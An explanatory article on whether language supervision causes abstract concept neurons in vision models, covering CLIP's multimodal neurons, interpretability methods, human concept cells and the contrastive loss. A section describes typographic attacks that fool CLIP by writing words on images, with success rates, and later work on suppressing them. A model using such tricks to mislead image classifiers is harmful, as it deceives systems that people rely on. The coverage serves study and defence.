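# Does Language Supervision Cause Abstract Concept Neurons in Vision Models?

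## What is an abstract concept neuron, and how are vision models trained?

An abstract concept neuron is a unit in an image network that responds to one idea across pictures that look different. The term is used in interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies what the internal parts of trained networks do. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described such units in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with their captions. The best known responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Most earlier image models learned without captions, and researchers disagree about whether the captions caused these neurons to form.

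### Neurons and what activates them

An image network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list produced by the layer below. A neuron, or unit, is one entry in such a list, and its value for a given image is its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which three neurons in one layer have the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron in the next layer multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the results: 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A last step replaces negative sums with zero, so this one stays at 0.666. Training adjusts the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a particular neuron will respond to. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, "neuron" usually means a whole filter, although some researchers call that a channel and use "neuron" for the filter's value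 at a single position.

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of real images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. However, this cannot separate what drives the neuron from what merely tends to appear in the same photographs. Feature visualization addresses this problem by generating an image that strongly activates the neuron. It starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would alter the activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces a kind of optical illusion full of fine-grained noise, so researchers add them, for example by shifting or rotating the image slightly between steps.

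The two methods work best together. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a neuron whose optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they used the procedure to generate several varied images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. The dataset images supported this, as one showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

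Even so, pictures of this kind do not prove what a neuron responds to. *Don't trust your eyes*, a 2023 paper on the reliability of feature visualizations, argues that one can construct a network in which the most activating natural images do not match what a unit usually responds to. This does not show that ordinary training produces such units, but it is a good reason to want further tests. One test is to switch the neuron off. In a scene classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, removing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. Another is to make artificial stimuli. For example, if someone claims that a neuron responds to a written word, researchers can draw the word on a blank background and record the activation.

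### A concept can have a direction and no neuron

Neurons and concepts do not always correspond one to one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though these share no visible feature. A network can also encode a concept without having a neuron for it. Suppose a layer has three neurons with the following activations.

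| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | (Neuron 1 + Neuron 2 − Neuron 3) ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Windmill | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Igloo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 also responds to windmills and neuron 2 to igloos, so neither is a lighthouse neuron. But the weighted sum in the last column is 1 for lighthouses and 0 for windmills and igloos. Neurons in the next layer compute weighted sums anyway, so they can readily use this information. Olah and colleagues call such a linear combination of a layer's neurons a direction. The name comes from treating each neuron as an axis in a space, where the layer's state is a point. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis.

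A common explanation for neurons with several unrelated meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The neurons in the table have several meanings without superposition, since there are only three concepts for three neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that concepts may lie along directions that do not line up with the neurons. This probably happens in CLIP. OpenAI reported that the model could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but its researchers looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and did not find one. They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated arrangement.

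This doesn't make single neurons arbitrary. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

A sparse feature is one of a long list of directions. This description assumes that a layer's activations on any one image are roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from the list. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives the standard notation, h ≈ zD, where h is the vector of the layer's d activations, D is a dictionary of c directions, typically with c larger than d, and z holds one coefficient for each direction, nearly all of them zero. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active parts, estimates both the dictionary and the coefficients. On the layer in the table, a successful one would return the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1),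 one for each kind of picture, without needing labels such as "lighthouse".

A sparse feature that responds to both drawings of spiders and the written word "spider" would show that a layer encodes the concept, but not that the layer has a spider neuron. Training on captions might well change which concepts have their own neuron while hardly changing which concepts the layer encodes, or the reverse, so experiments on one of these questions do not settle the other.

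### Three ways to train a vision model

Label supervision, the oldest of the three, uses images that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes. The usual dataset is ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network produces one score per class, and training raises the score of the correct one.

Such labels differ from very short captions because the words never enter the training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that most datasets attach only a number to each image and keep a separate file that maps the numbers to English names. Some datasets, including one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, appear to have come without that file. Shuffling the names in the file would not change the trained classifier's weights. ImageNet has separate classes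 for the crane that flies and the crane on a building site, and the classifier gets no information that they share a name. Language still influences the labels slightly, because people who think in nouns chose the classes, and the classes determine which images count as alike. But a class number for spiders contains nothing that could connect the animal to the written word "spider".

Image-only self-supervision also drops the labels and gets its training signal from the images themselves. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, DINO, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO uses self-distillation, in which a student network is trained to match the output of a teacher network of the same design. It cuts two large crops and several small ones from each image and randomly changes their colour and blur. The student processes all of the crops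 and the teacher only the large ones, and training pushes the student's output on one crop towards the teacher's output on another. To match a crop of a dog's ear to a crop of the whole dog, the student has to produce something that the two have in common. The teacher isn't trained directly, and its weights are a slow running average of the student's. Because the two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every input, DINO also recentres and sharpens the teacher's outputs.

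Caron and colleagues trained models on ImageNet without its labels, and the models still learned to group images by category. They used the labels only after training, to classify each test image by a vote among the most similar training images. A small DINO model reached 78.3% accuracy this way.

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained masked autoencoders (MAE) to predict missing pixels in images. They cut each image into a grid of patches and hid about 75% of them at random. They hid so many because neighbouring patches are so similar that a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. An encoder processes the visible patches, a small decoder predicts the hidden ones, and the loss counts errors only on the hidden patches. After training, the researchers discarded the decoder and kept the encoder. When they trained a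 linear classifier on the frozen encoder's output, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as they raised the proportion of hidden patches to its best value. A linear classifier uses weighted sums of the encoder's output, so this is evidence that object categories lie along directions in that output, but it doesn't show whether any category has its own neuron.

Language supervision pairs each image with running text. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, choosing texts that contained at least one of 500,000 search terms. The model has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs, and the model is trained to match every image with its caption by moving the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs farther apart. A caption can mention a person,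 a city, a brand or a joke, none of which appears on a list of 1,000 object classes. After training, the text encoder can turn class names into a classifier, which is how CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training photographs.

CLIP's image encoder takes only pixels as input, so captions affect it only through the training signal. But its training images include writing on signs, packaging and the like, and they are far more numerous and varied than ImageNet's photographs. A comparison of CLIP with an ImageNet classifier therefore varies the training images as well as the supervision.

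### Four grades of abstraction

A neuron can be called "abstract" for several abilities, some much harder to achieve than others. The easiest is responding to the same category across poses. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on labels, that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face.

It is harder for a neuron to respond to the same category across photographs, drawings and logos. A panda neuron at this level of abstraction would respond to a photograph of a panda, a pencil sketch of one and the World Wide Fund for Nature's panda logo. The images differ in colour, texture and detail, but they share some of the panda's shape.

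One grade of abstraction joins a thing to its written name. The letters of "spider" do not look like a spider, and Finnish uses a different string of letters for the same animal, so a network that connects the word to the animal must have learned the connection from something other than resemblance. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron belongs to this grade. The last grade joins a thing to its cultural associations. OpenAI describes a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", a link based on what people do with money rather than on how pigs look.

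The dispute over captions is mostly about written names and cultural associations. Few people doubt that a network can learn to recognize a dog from behind without captions, and sketches at least resemble what they depict. Captions seem the natural source of names and associations, though writing in the training images could in principle supply some of these too.

### Concept cells in the human brain

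The standard for comparison comes from neuroscience. In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin independently proposed that single cells or small groups of cells might represent particular familiar things. Lettvin's version gave the idea its nickname, the grandmother cell. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review of the field, notes that the proposals were hard to test until researchers could record from individual cells in people.

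In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from single neurons in eight epilepsy patients. Drugs did not control the patients' seizures, so doctors had implanted electrodes deep in their brains to find where the seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The team noted which pictures set off a response and later showed the patient three to eight different views of the subject of each one.

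Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units, each either a single cell or a small cluster of cells that the electrode could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of those 132, 51 had an invariant response, meaning that it picked out the pictures of one person or thing better than any of 99 random groupings of pictures. Only eight units responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name.

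The most famous of the eight units was in one patient's right anterior hippocampus. It responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to a drawing of her, but not to other drawings. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of another woman in the costume, and it responded to her name written on the screen. Another patient's unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to its name, and to pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house, so its response depended on what the patient thought the pictures showed.

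Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against reading this as one cell per concept. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different individuals or things, and with an average of about 90 pictures per session, they could test only a small fraction of what might make a cell respond. The review adds that the cell known for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, which looks more like association than identity. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* later found more cells that respond to names. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching written name. The interpretation remains contested, and according to Feucht and Bau, Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 study, has since come to doubt this line of work.

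The human recordings are also limited as evidence about captions, because they cannot show what a brain, or a network, would have learned from pictures alone. The patients were between 17 and 47 years old and had spent years encountering famous faces together with famous names. Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought the cells' responses probably arose from this experience of associating pictures and words with the same person.

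## What did researchers find inside CLIP in 2021?

CLIP's image encoder, like the epilepsy patients' brains, was exposed to language, since all of its training pictures came with words. But unlike with the patients, researchers can run any image through it and record every neuron. Goh and colleagues did this in an article published on 4 March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced the model. They examined CLIP models of several sizes and found multimodal neurons in all of them, meaning neurons on the image side that respond both to a thing and to its written name. Most of their detailed results come from the final convolutional layer of RN50x4, a scaled-up version of the standard convolutional network ResNet-50. That layer has about 2,560 neurons.

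The basic finding doesn't involve the text encoder. When Goh and colleagues report that a neuron responds to a word, they mean that it responds to a picture of the word. They thought it less interesting that the image side agrees with the text encoder, because CLIP is trained to make the two agree.

### How the researchers examined the neurons

The team used the two standard tools, dataset examples and feature visualization. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most.

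Feature visualization works poorly on a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the generated picture tends to mix them or to show only one. The team therefore steered it towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. They collected images of the theme and trained a linear classifier on the network's lower layers to tell these from ordinary images. Then they searched for the image x that maximizes

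f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations, f computes the neuron's activation from that list, and w holds the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f measures how much each lower-layer activation affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term therefore rewards signs of the theme mainly where they affect the neuron. A search steered towards text will tend to produce text even for a neuron that hardly responds to it, so showing the neuron images of rendered words is a better test of whether it responds to text.

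### The Spider-Man neuron

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the first multimodal neuron, neuron 244 in RN50x4, while looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spider-themed icons and images of the word "spider". It also responds to Peter Parker and to other heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films, so its range extends beyond things that look like spiders to the whole fictional world of Spider-Man.

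Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's neuron for a comic-book hero with unit 483 of InceptionV1, the label-trained classifier. Unit 483 responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The contrast is striking, but it rests on one unit from each network, and a general face detector is a poor match for a neuron that responds to one character. The networks also differ in size and design, as well as in training images and supervision.

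### Persons, regions, emotions and other families

The team checked a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer to see how many a person could make sense of. They judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated but recognizable things. The team could not interpret the remaining 6%. A neuron that responds only to dogs' heads would count as interpretable, so the 76% is not a count of abstract neurons, and it can't be used to work out how many neurons respond to written names.

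The researchers then sorted selected neurons from four CLIP models into families by hand. Holiday neurons responded to a holiday's name, decorations and customs. Brand neurons responded to a company much as person neurons responded to a celebrity. A large group, which the team called abstract concept neurons in a narrower sense of the phrase, fitted none of the other families. Even neurons that seemed simple responded to writing. One for the colour yellow also responded to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

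Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy", while the surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to shocked people whose faces are mostly hidden. Region neurons respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of a region's most common ethnic group, and many respond to their region on an unlabelled world map. For 64 neurons (2.5%) in RN50x4, the five rendered words that produced the strongest responses were all geographic. The team's looser estimate was that about 4% of neurons are region neurons. Some of the associations are prejudices. For example, an immigration neuron responds to Latin America.

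CLIP models differ in which regions have their own neuron. Every CLIP model the team examined had an Australia neuron, but some had none for the United Kingdom, perhaps because a Europe neuron covered it. This complicates comparisons between models trained with and without captions, because a network may lack a particular neuron only by chance in that training run.

Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every model, and they studied the one in RN50x4 closely. They divided its range of activations into equal steps and drew images from each step, about 650 in all. Someone who could not see the activations then labelled the images by hand. Of the images that activated the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. (Thirty standard deviations would be absurd on a bell curve, but neuron activations have much thicker tails.)

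This shows that a very high activation nearly always means Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump produces one. To see how the neuron responded to different people, the team searched for photographs of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone, which kept the setting roughly constant. The neuron responded most to Trump and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. produced negative activations. Goh and colleagues therefore preferred to compare such neurons to topics rather than to the grandmother cells of neuroscience.

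### Concepts without a neuron

Most of the people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own and are represented by combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. San Francisco has no neuron of its own either, but it is harder to explain because OpenAI's researchers could not break its representation down into meaningful parts such as "California" and "city".

Combinations were easier to find for emotions. English has many more words for feelings than RN50x4 has emotion neurons, so the team calculated which image-side neurons contribute most to matching captions like "I feel bored". They then looked for small sets of neurons that distinguish one feeling from another. "Bored" came out as roughly relaxed plus grumpy, and "jealous" as success plus grumpy. As a check, they artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each combination while the network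 processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. The researchers cleaned up the combinations by hand, so these should not be taken too literally, but the check shows that the neurons influence CLIP's output.

The team also built an ImageNet classifier that used only three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of images, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few neurons. The result also suggests that a handwritten word might change the model's answer if the few neurons that decide the class also respond to writing.

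### Writing that overrides the picture

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used writing to classify images, he proposed what they called typographic attacks, in which someone adds a word to a picture to change the model's answer. In one example, the CLIP model RN50x4 gave a photograph of a chihuahua its highest score, 17.5%, for "Chihuahua". After the researchers wrote "pizza" across the photograph eight times, "pizza" scored 83.7% and "Chihuahua" scored 1.5%.

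They tested each attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The model classified 74.2% of these correctly before the words were added. An attack succeeded if the model ranked the intended class first.

| Text added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
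| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

"Shark" is nearly the name of its class, but "trash", "meow" and "$$$" are not, so the model is doing more than matching text against a list of class names. The researchers found these three attacks by looking for neurons that respond to particular text. For example, the neuron that responds to waste containers also responds to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and to necklaces. The researchers could use the neurons to predict which words would work, which is good evidence that the neurons carry the effect of writing to the output. However, bins often have "trash" written on them, so a network could learn the letters as part of what a bin looks like. Pictures of cats rarely include the word "meow" outside internet memes, but CLIP's training pictures may well include those memes.

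Goh and colleagues compared the attacks to the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. CLIP cannot slow down in this way, but it made many errors. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale with a convolutional CLIP. On white backgrounds, the model chose the colour the word spelled for 81.1% of the images and the colour of the letters for 16.7%. Changing the wording of the question hardly helped. When asked for the font colour in tests with coloured backgrounds, the model still chose the colour the word spelled 59.5% of the time and the colour of the letters 2.35% of the time.

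CLIP's reading also has limits. The team found neurons that respond to "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias", although the training data was filtered to be English. But they found no case of the model connecting a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Arabic or Japanese writing activated only the neurons for the matching region. A few neurons respond mainly to spelling, such as one for words that end in "-ing". Some polysemantic neurons respond to concepts whose names look alike, including one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers couldn't rule out coincidence, but such a neuron would be hard to explain without written or spoken language somewhere in the training.

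### Does the finding hold in later versions of CLIP?

Later studies of convolutional CLIP found many more neurons that respond to text. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) compares two automatic methods for labelling 512 neurons in the last layer of the smaller ResNet-50 version. The older method labelled 168 of them, about a third, simply as "text". For many of these, the newer method found the specific word that activated the neuron, or a subject such as video games. This third is not an estimate of how common multimodal neurons are, because responding to a word does not by itself make a neuron multimodal. Arias and colleagues found that neurons for particular colour words become more common in deeper layers. Fewer neurons responded to both a colour and its name, and some of these were in fairly shallow layers, where earlier studies had not reported multimodal neurons.

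Most later work concerns a different design, the vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches and becomes the model's output. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the attention layers alternate with layers called MLPs. When researchers refer to a transformer's neurons, they usually mean the units in its MLPs.

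These neurons seem to match single concepts less neatly than those of 2021. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced how each neuron influences the output through the attention heads that follow it. Each neuron had a significant influence on fewer than 2% of images, but those images often had little in common, and one neuron pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". Many neurons also encoded the same concept, so removing one revealed little because others compensated. The team used overlaps between concepts to generate pictures to fool the model. CLIP mistook about 23 of 100 generated pictures of dogs for deer, compared with 0.3 on average when the team picked neurons at random.

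*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an even starker result. It introduces a score for how similar the images that activate a neuron are, weighted by how strongly they activate it. In five layers of a large transformer CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best sparse features scored up to 1.00. The neurons here are entries in the class token rather than MLP neurons, so the result does not directly apply to the ones Gandelsman and colleagues studied. More importantly, the score measures similarity with DINOv2, an image-only model. The Spider-Man neuron became famous for responding to both photographs of spiders and the word "spider", but a neuron like that will score low if DINOv2 represents the two as dissimilar.

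In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) likewise used sparse features because they considered the transformer's own units too hard to interpret. In four sizes of CLIP, they found hundreds of features that influenced predictions in unexpected ways, many related to writing in the image or to words with several meanings. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that 10–15% of neurons and features could be used to steer the model's output. They also made typographic attacks less effective by suppressing selected features. Transformer versions of CLIP therefore respond to written words, but the evidence for single neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name is much weaker in these models than in RN50x4.

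Transformers recognize written words largely through attention heads. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote misleading class names on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At each layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the class token, one to identify the pictured object and one to identify the added word. Accuracy on objects rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on words stayed low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half and ended above 99% in every model tested. The abrupt rise came just after a few heads that attend unusually strongly to text in an image. One of these heads also attended more strongly to ordinary photographs that contained watermarks or copyright notices.

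To test whether such heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues stopped them from writing to the class token. They needed to switch off at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Accuracy at recognizing objects rose by up to 22 percentage points on the photographs with misleading words and fell by less than one point on the originals.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, then examined what such heads encode. They trained sparse features separately for each head in five transformer versions of CLIP. Some heads had mostly features for visible things, such as Siamese cats. Others had mostly features for lettering, including one that responds to both "Tamron" and "Tabor", which look alike but have unrelated meanings. Redirecting the lettering heads' attention away from the image improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9%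 and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%. If this division holds generally, the heads at its extremes handle spelling and appearance separately, and the link between the word "spider" and the animal must arise elsewhere, perhaps where the heads' outputs combine in the class token. But the researchers didn't classify the heads between the extremes, and some of those may handle both.

### What the 2021 article claimed about captions

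Goh and colleagues wrote that CLIP's abstract features "might be seen as the natural result of aligning vision and text". They expected language models to learn abstract topics. Training requires the image encoder to match the text encoder, so if the text encoder represents a caption by its topic, either it has to give up its topics or the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts. They called this "inverse grounding" because vision gains abstract features from language, whereas grounding usually means that a language model learns about the world from another source, such as images. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the captions.

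The researchers wrote that earlier models might also contain multimodal neurons that nobody had discovered yet. They presumed that face-recognition models have person neurons too, and thought CLIP's were new because they also respond to writing and cultural associations. They noticed that CLIP's neurons roughly reproduce ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, such as birds and dogs, and suggested that this kind of hierarchy might be universal in learning systems. If so, it would not depend on captions. They were more confident about typographic attacks, asserting that these work only on models with multimodal neurons, but they didn't report trying one on an image-only model. Later experiments have tried such tests.

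The article's closest thing to a controlled comparison is a remark about an earlier variant of CLIP, which its developers had trained to generate captions word by word instead of matching images with captions. The variant's features seemed "pretty similar", which suggests that the matching objective is not essential. But the variant also learned from captions, so this comparison cannot show whether captions are essential. To test that, the team would have needed to examine an image-only model trained on the same pictures as CLIP, which they did not do.

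## How could captions create such neurons, and what else could?

The claim that captions caused CLIP's multimodal neurons means that the same network would have had fewer of these neurons, or none, if it had been trained without captions on the same images and with the same amount of computation.

The claim that captions cause abstract concept neurons has stronger and weaker versions. The stronger version is that captions are necessary, so no training on images alone would produce such neurons. The weaker version is that captions only make the neurons more likely or easier to form, so an image-only model would need many more pictures to form as many. A separate claim is that captions are sufficient, meaning that training with them reliably produces the neurons whatever the network's design.

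A single image-only model with a neuron that responds to both spiders and the written word "spider" would show that captions aren't necessary for such neurons, though captions might still make them far more common. Captions are probably not sufficient on their own. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but all of these were convolutional networks. The evidence for such neurons is much weaker in the transformer versions of CLIP, which also learned from captions.

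CLIP's training objective requires captions, so an experimenter who removes them also has to replace the objective with another, such as DINO's or a masked autoencoder's. The choice of replacement could change the result, since a DINO model might have a spider neuron even if a masked autoencoder trained on the same pictures did not.

Even if captions were removed from training, language would still influence the choice of pictures. Radford and colleagues found their pictures using search terms that included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, the titles of its popular articles, and entries from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Training an image-only model on these pictures would therefore show what captions add as a training signal, but not the full effect of language.

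### How the loss brings images together

CLIP scales the vectors of all images and captions to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of N pairs, let vᵢ be the vector of image i and tᵢ the vector of its caption. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives the loss in its usual form. One part measures how well the model matches image i to its caption:

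Aᵢ = −log [ exp(vᵢ · tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · tⱼ / τ) ]

The other part measures how well it matches caption i to its image:

Bᵢ = −log [ exp(tᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ · vⱼ / τ) ]

Here j runs over all N pairs in the batch, and log is the natural logarithm. The full loss is the average of all these terms:

L = (1/2N) Σᵢ (Aᵢ + Bᵢ)

The fraction inside each logarithm is the probability the model gives to the correct match, so the loss is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of every correct match. The temperature τ is positive, and a smaller τ makes small differences in similarity matter more. CLIP learns τ during training, starting from 0.07. Radford and colleagues didn't let it fall below 0.01 because training became unstable below that.

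Suppose that CLIP's vectors had only two coordinates. One training picture shows a spider and has the caption "a spider in its web". Another, in a different batch, shows a T-shirt printed with the word "spider" and has the caption "my new spider T-shirt". Assume that the text encoder gives both captions the vector (1, 0) and that τ is 0.5. Each batch also contains a picture of a bridge and a picture of a teapot. The bridge picture and its caption both have the vector (0, 1), and the teapot picture and its caption both have (0, −1).

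At first the spider photograph has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so its similarities to the spider, bridge and teapot captions are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.8. Dividing these by τ and taking exponentials gives 3.32, 4.95 and 0.20. The correct caption's probability is 3.32 / 8.47 = 0.39, and −log 0.39 is about 0.94. The model would wrongly choose the bridge caption. The T-shirt starts at (0.6, −0.8), which gives the same numbers with the bridge and teapot swapped, so one table covers both batches.

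| Spider photograph | T-shirt | Similarity of the two images | A for each image | Full loss L of each batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption, so the photograph and the T-shirt end up close together because their captions are close together. The loss never compares the two images directly. This is how "inverse grounding" would work.

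Real captions that share a word still have different vectors, since "my new spider T-shirt" is also about clothes. But CLIP's vectors have hundreds of coordinates, so two captions can agree along one direction and differ along others. The model has to tell two such image-caption pairs apart only when they are in the same batch, which is rare. Radford and colleagues collected at most 20,000 pairs for each search term, out of 400 million. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, that averages fewer than two per batch for a term such as "spider". Training therefore pushes the model much more to separate spiders from other subjects than to separate spiders from spider T-shirts.

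The example assumes that the image encoder can learn to read the text on the T-shirt and that the text encoder gives captions about spiders similar embeddings. It shows that a shared direction would lower the loss, but not that training will produce one.

### From a shared direction to a single neuron

In the example, "spider" lies along the first coordinate only because (1, 0) makes the arithmetic easy. If we rotate every image and caption vector by 45 degrees, the spider captions move to (0.71, 0.71), which uses both coordinates equally. The dot products and the loss stay the same. Captions can therefore explain why CLIP has a spider direction, but something else has to explain why that direction lines up with a neuron.

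The usual candidate is ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero. It acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) explains that, with two neurons, ReLU moves every point that is positive on the first axis and negative on the second onto the first axis, so only the first neuron is active.

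Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether the neuron axes matter. In a network without ReLU or a similar step, the next layer can undo any rotation, so a neuron could represent anything. The team trained an ordinary convolutional network to 92% accuracy on small photographs in ten classes. They then rotated its layers at random, one after another, freezing each rotated layer and retraining those above it. The retrained networks did much worse, about as badly as if the frozen layers had never been trained. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) changed the activation function to favour other directions, and the activations clustered around those directions instead.

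There may be more than one good set of neurons. Brown and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights did not converge on the same neurons, even when the networks were very wide. But *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that two such networks match better neuron by neuron than after a random rotation. Training seems to reproduce neurons only partly, which fits the finding that some CLIP models have a United Kingdom neuron and others do not.

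ReLU makes the axes special, but a neuron could still respond to a mixture of concepts. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, offer a reason why it might not. They assume that activations cannot be negative and that high activations are costly. Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary between −a and a around an average of zero, with variance σ². A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can fall as low as −1.4a, so it needs a constant of 1.4a added to keep it from going negative. A neuron that computes e₁ alone has the same variance but needs a constant of only a. The average squared activation is the variance plus the square of the constant:

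- for the mixed neuron, σ² + 1.96a²
- for the pure neuron, σ² + a²

Whittington and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear model with a fixed total variance, every neuron responds to at most one factor in the most efficient solutions. In their simulations, the later layers of deep networks also separated the factors. Adding a sparsity penalty did not have this effect, although sparsity is often credited with producing such neurons. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives conditions under which non-negativity also guarantees that all optimal networks have the same neurons, differing only in their order. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training doesn't meet these conditions.

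*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) extends the theory to networks that learn from class labels. It models images as generated from hidden variables, which play the role of concepts. If a network has enough neurons, the best solution recovers the variables that affect the labels, but only up to a linear mixture, so each variable has a direction but not necessarily its own neuron. For each neuron to encode exactly one variable, the theory also requires non-negative activations, a penalty on high activations, and exactly as many neurons as variables. In simulations, networks with and without ReLU recovered the variables as directions almost perfectly. Only networks with ReLU gave each variable its own neuron, and only when the variables were sparse and non-negative.

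CLIP probably doesn't meet these conditions either. The layer that Goh and colleagues studied has far fewer neurons than there were search terms. The theory may explain why neurons tend to specialize, but it does not explain why Spider-Man has his own neuron and San Francisco does not. It also applies less well to a transformer's class token, because no step like ReLU acts directly on the token's individual entries. This may partly explain why those entries looked so hard to interpret.

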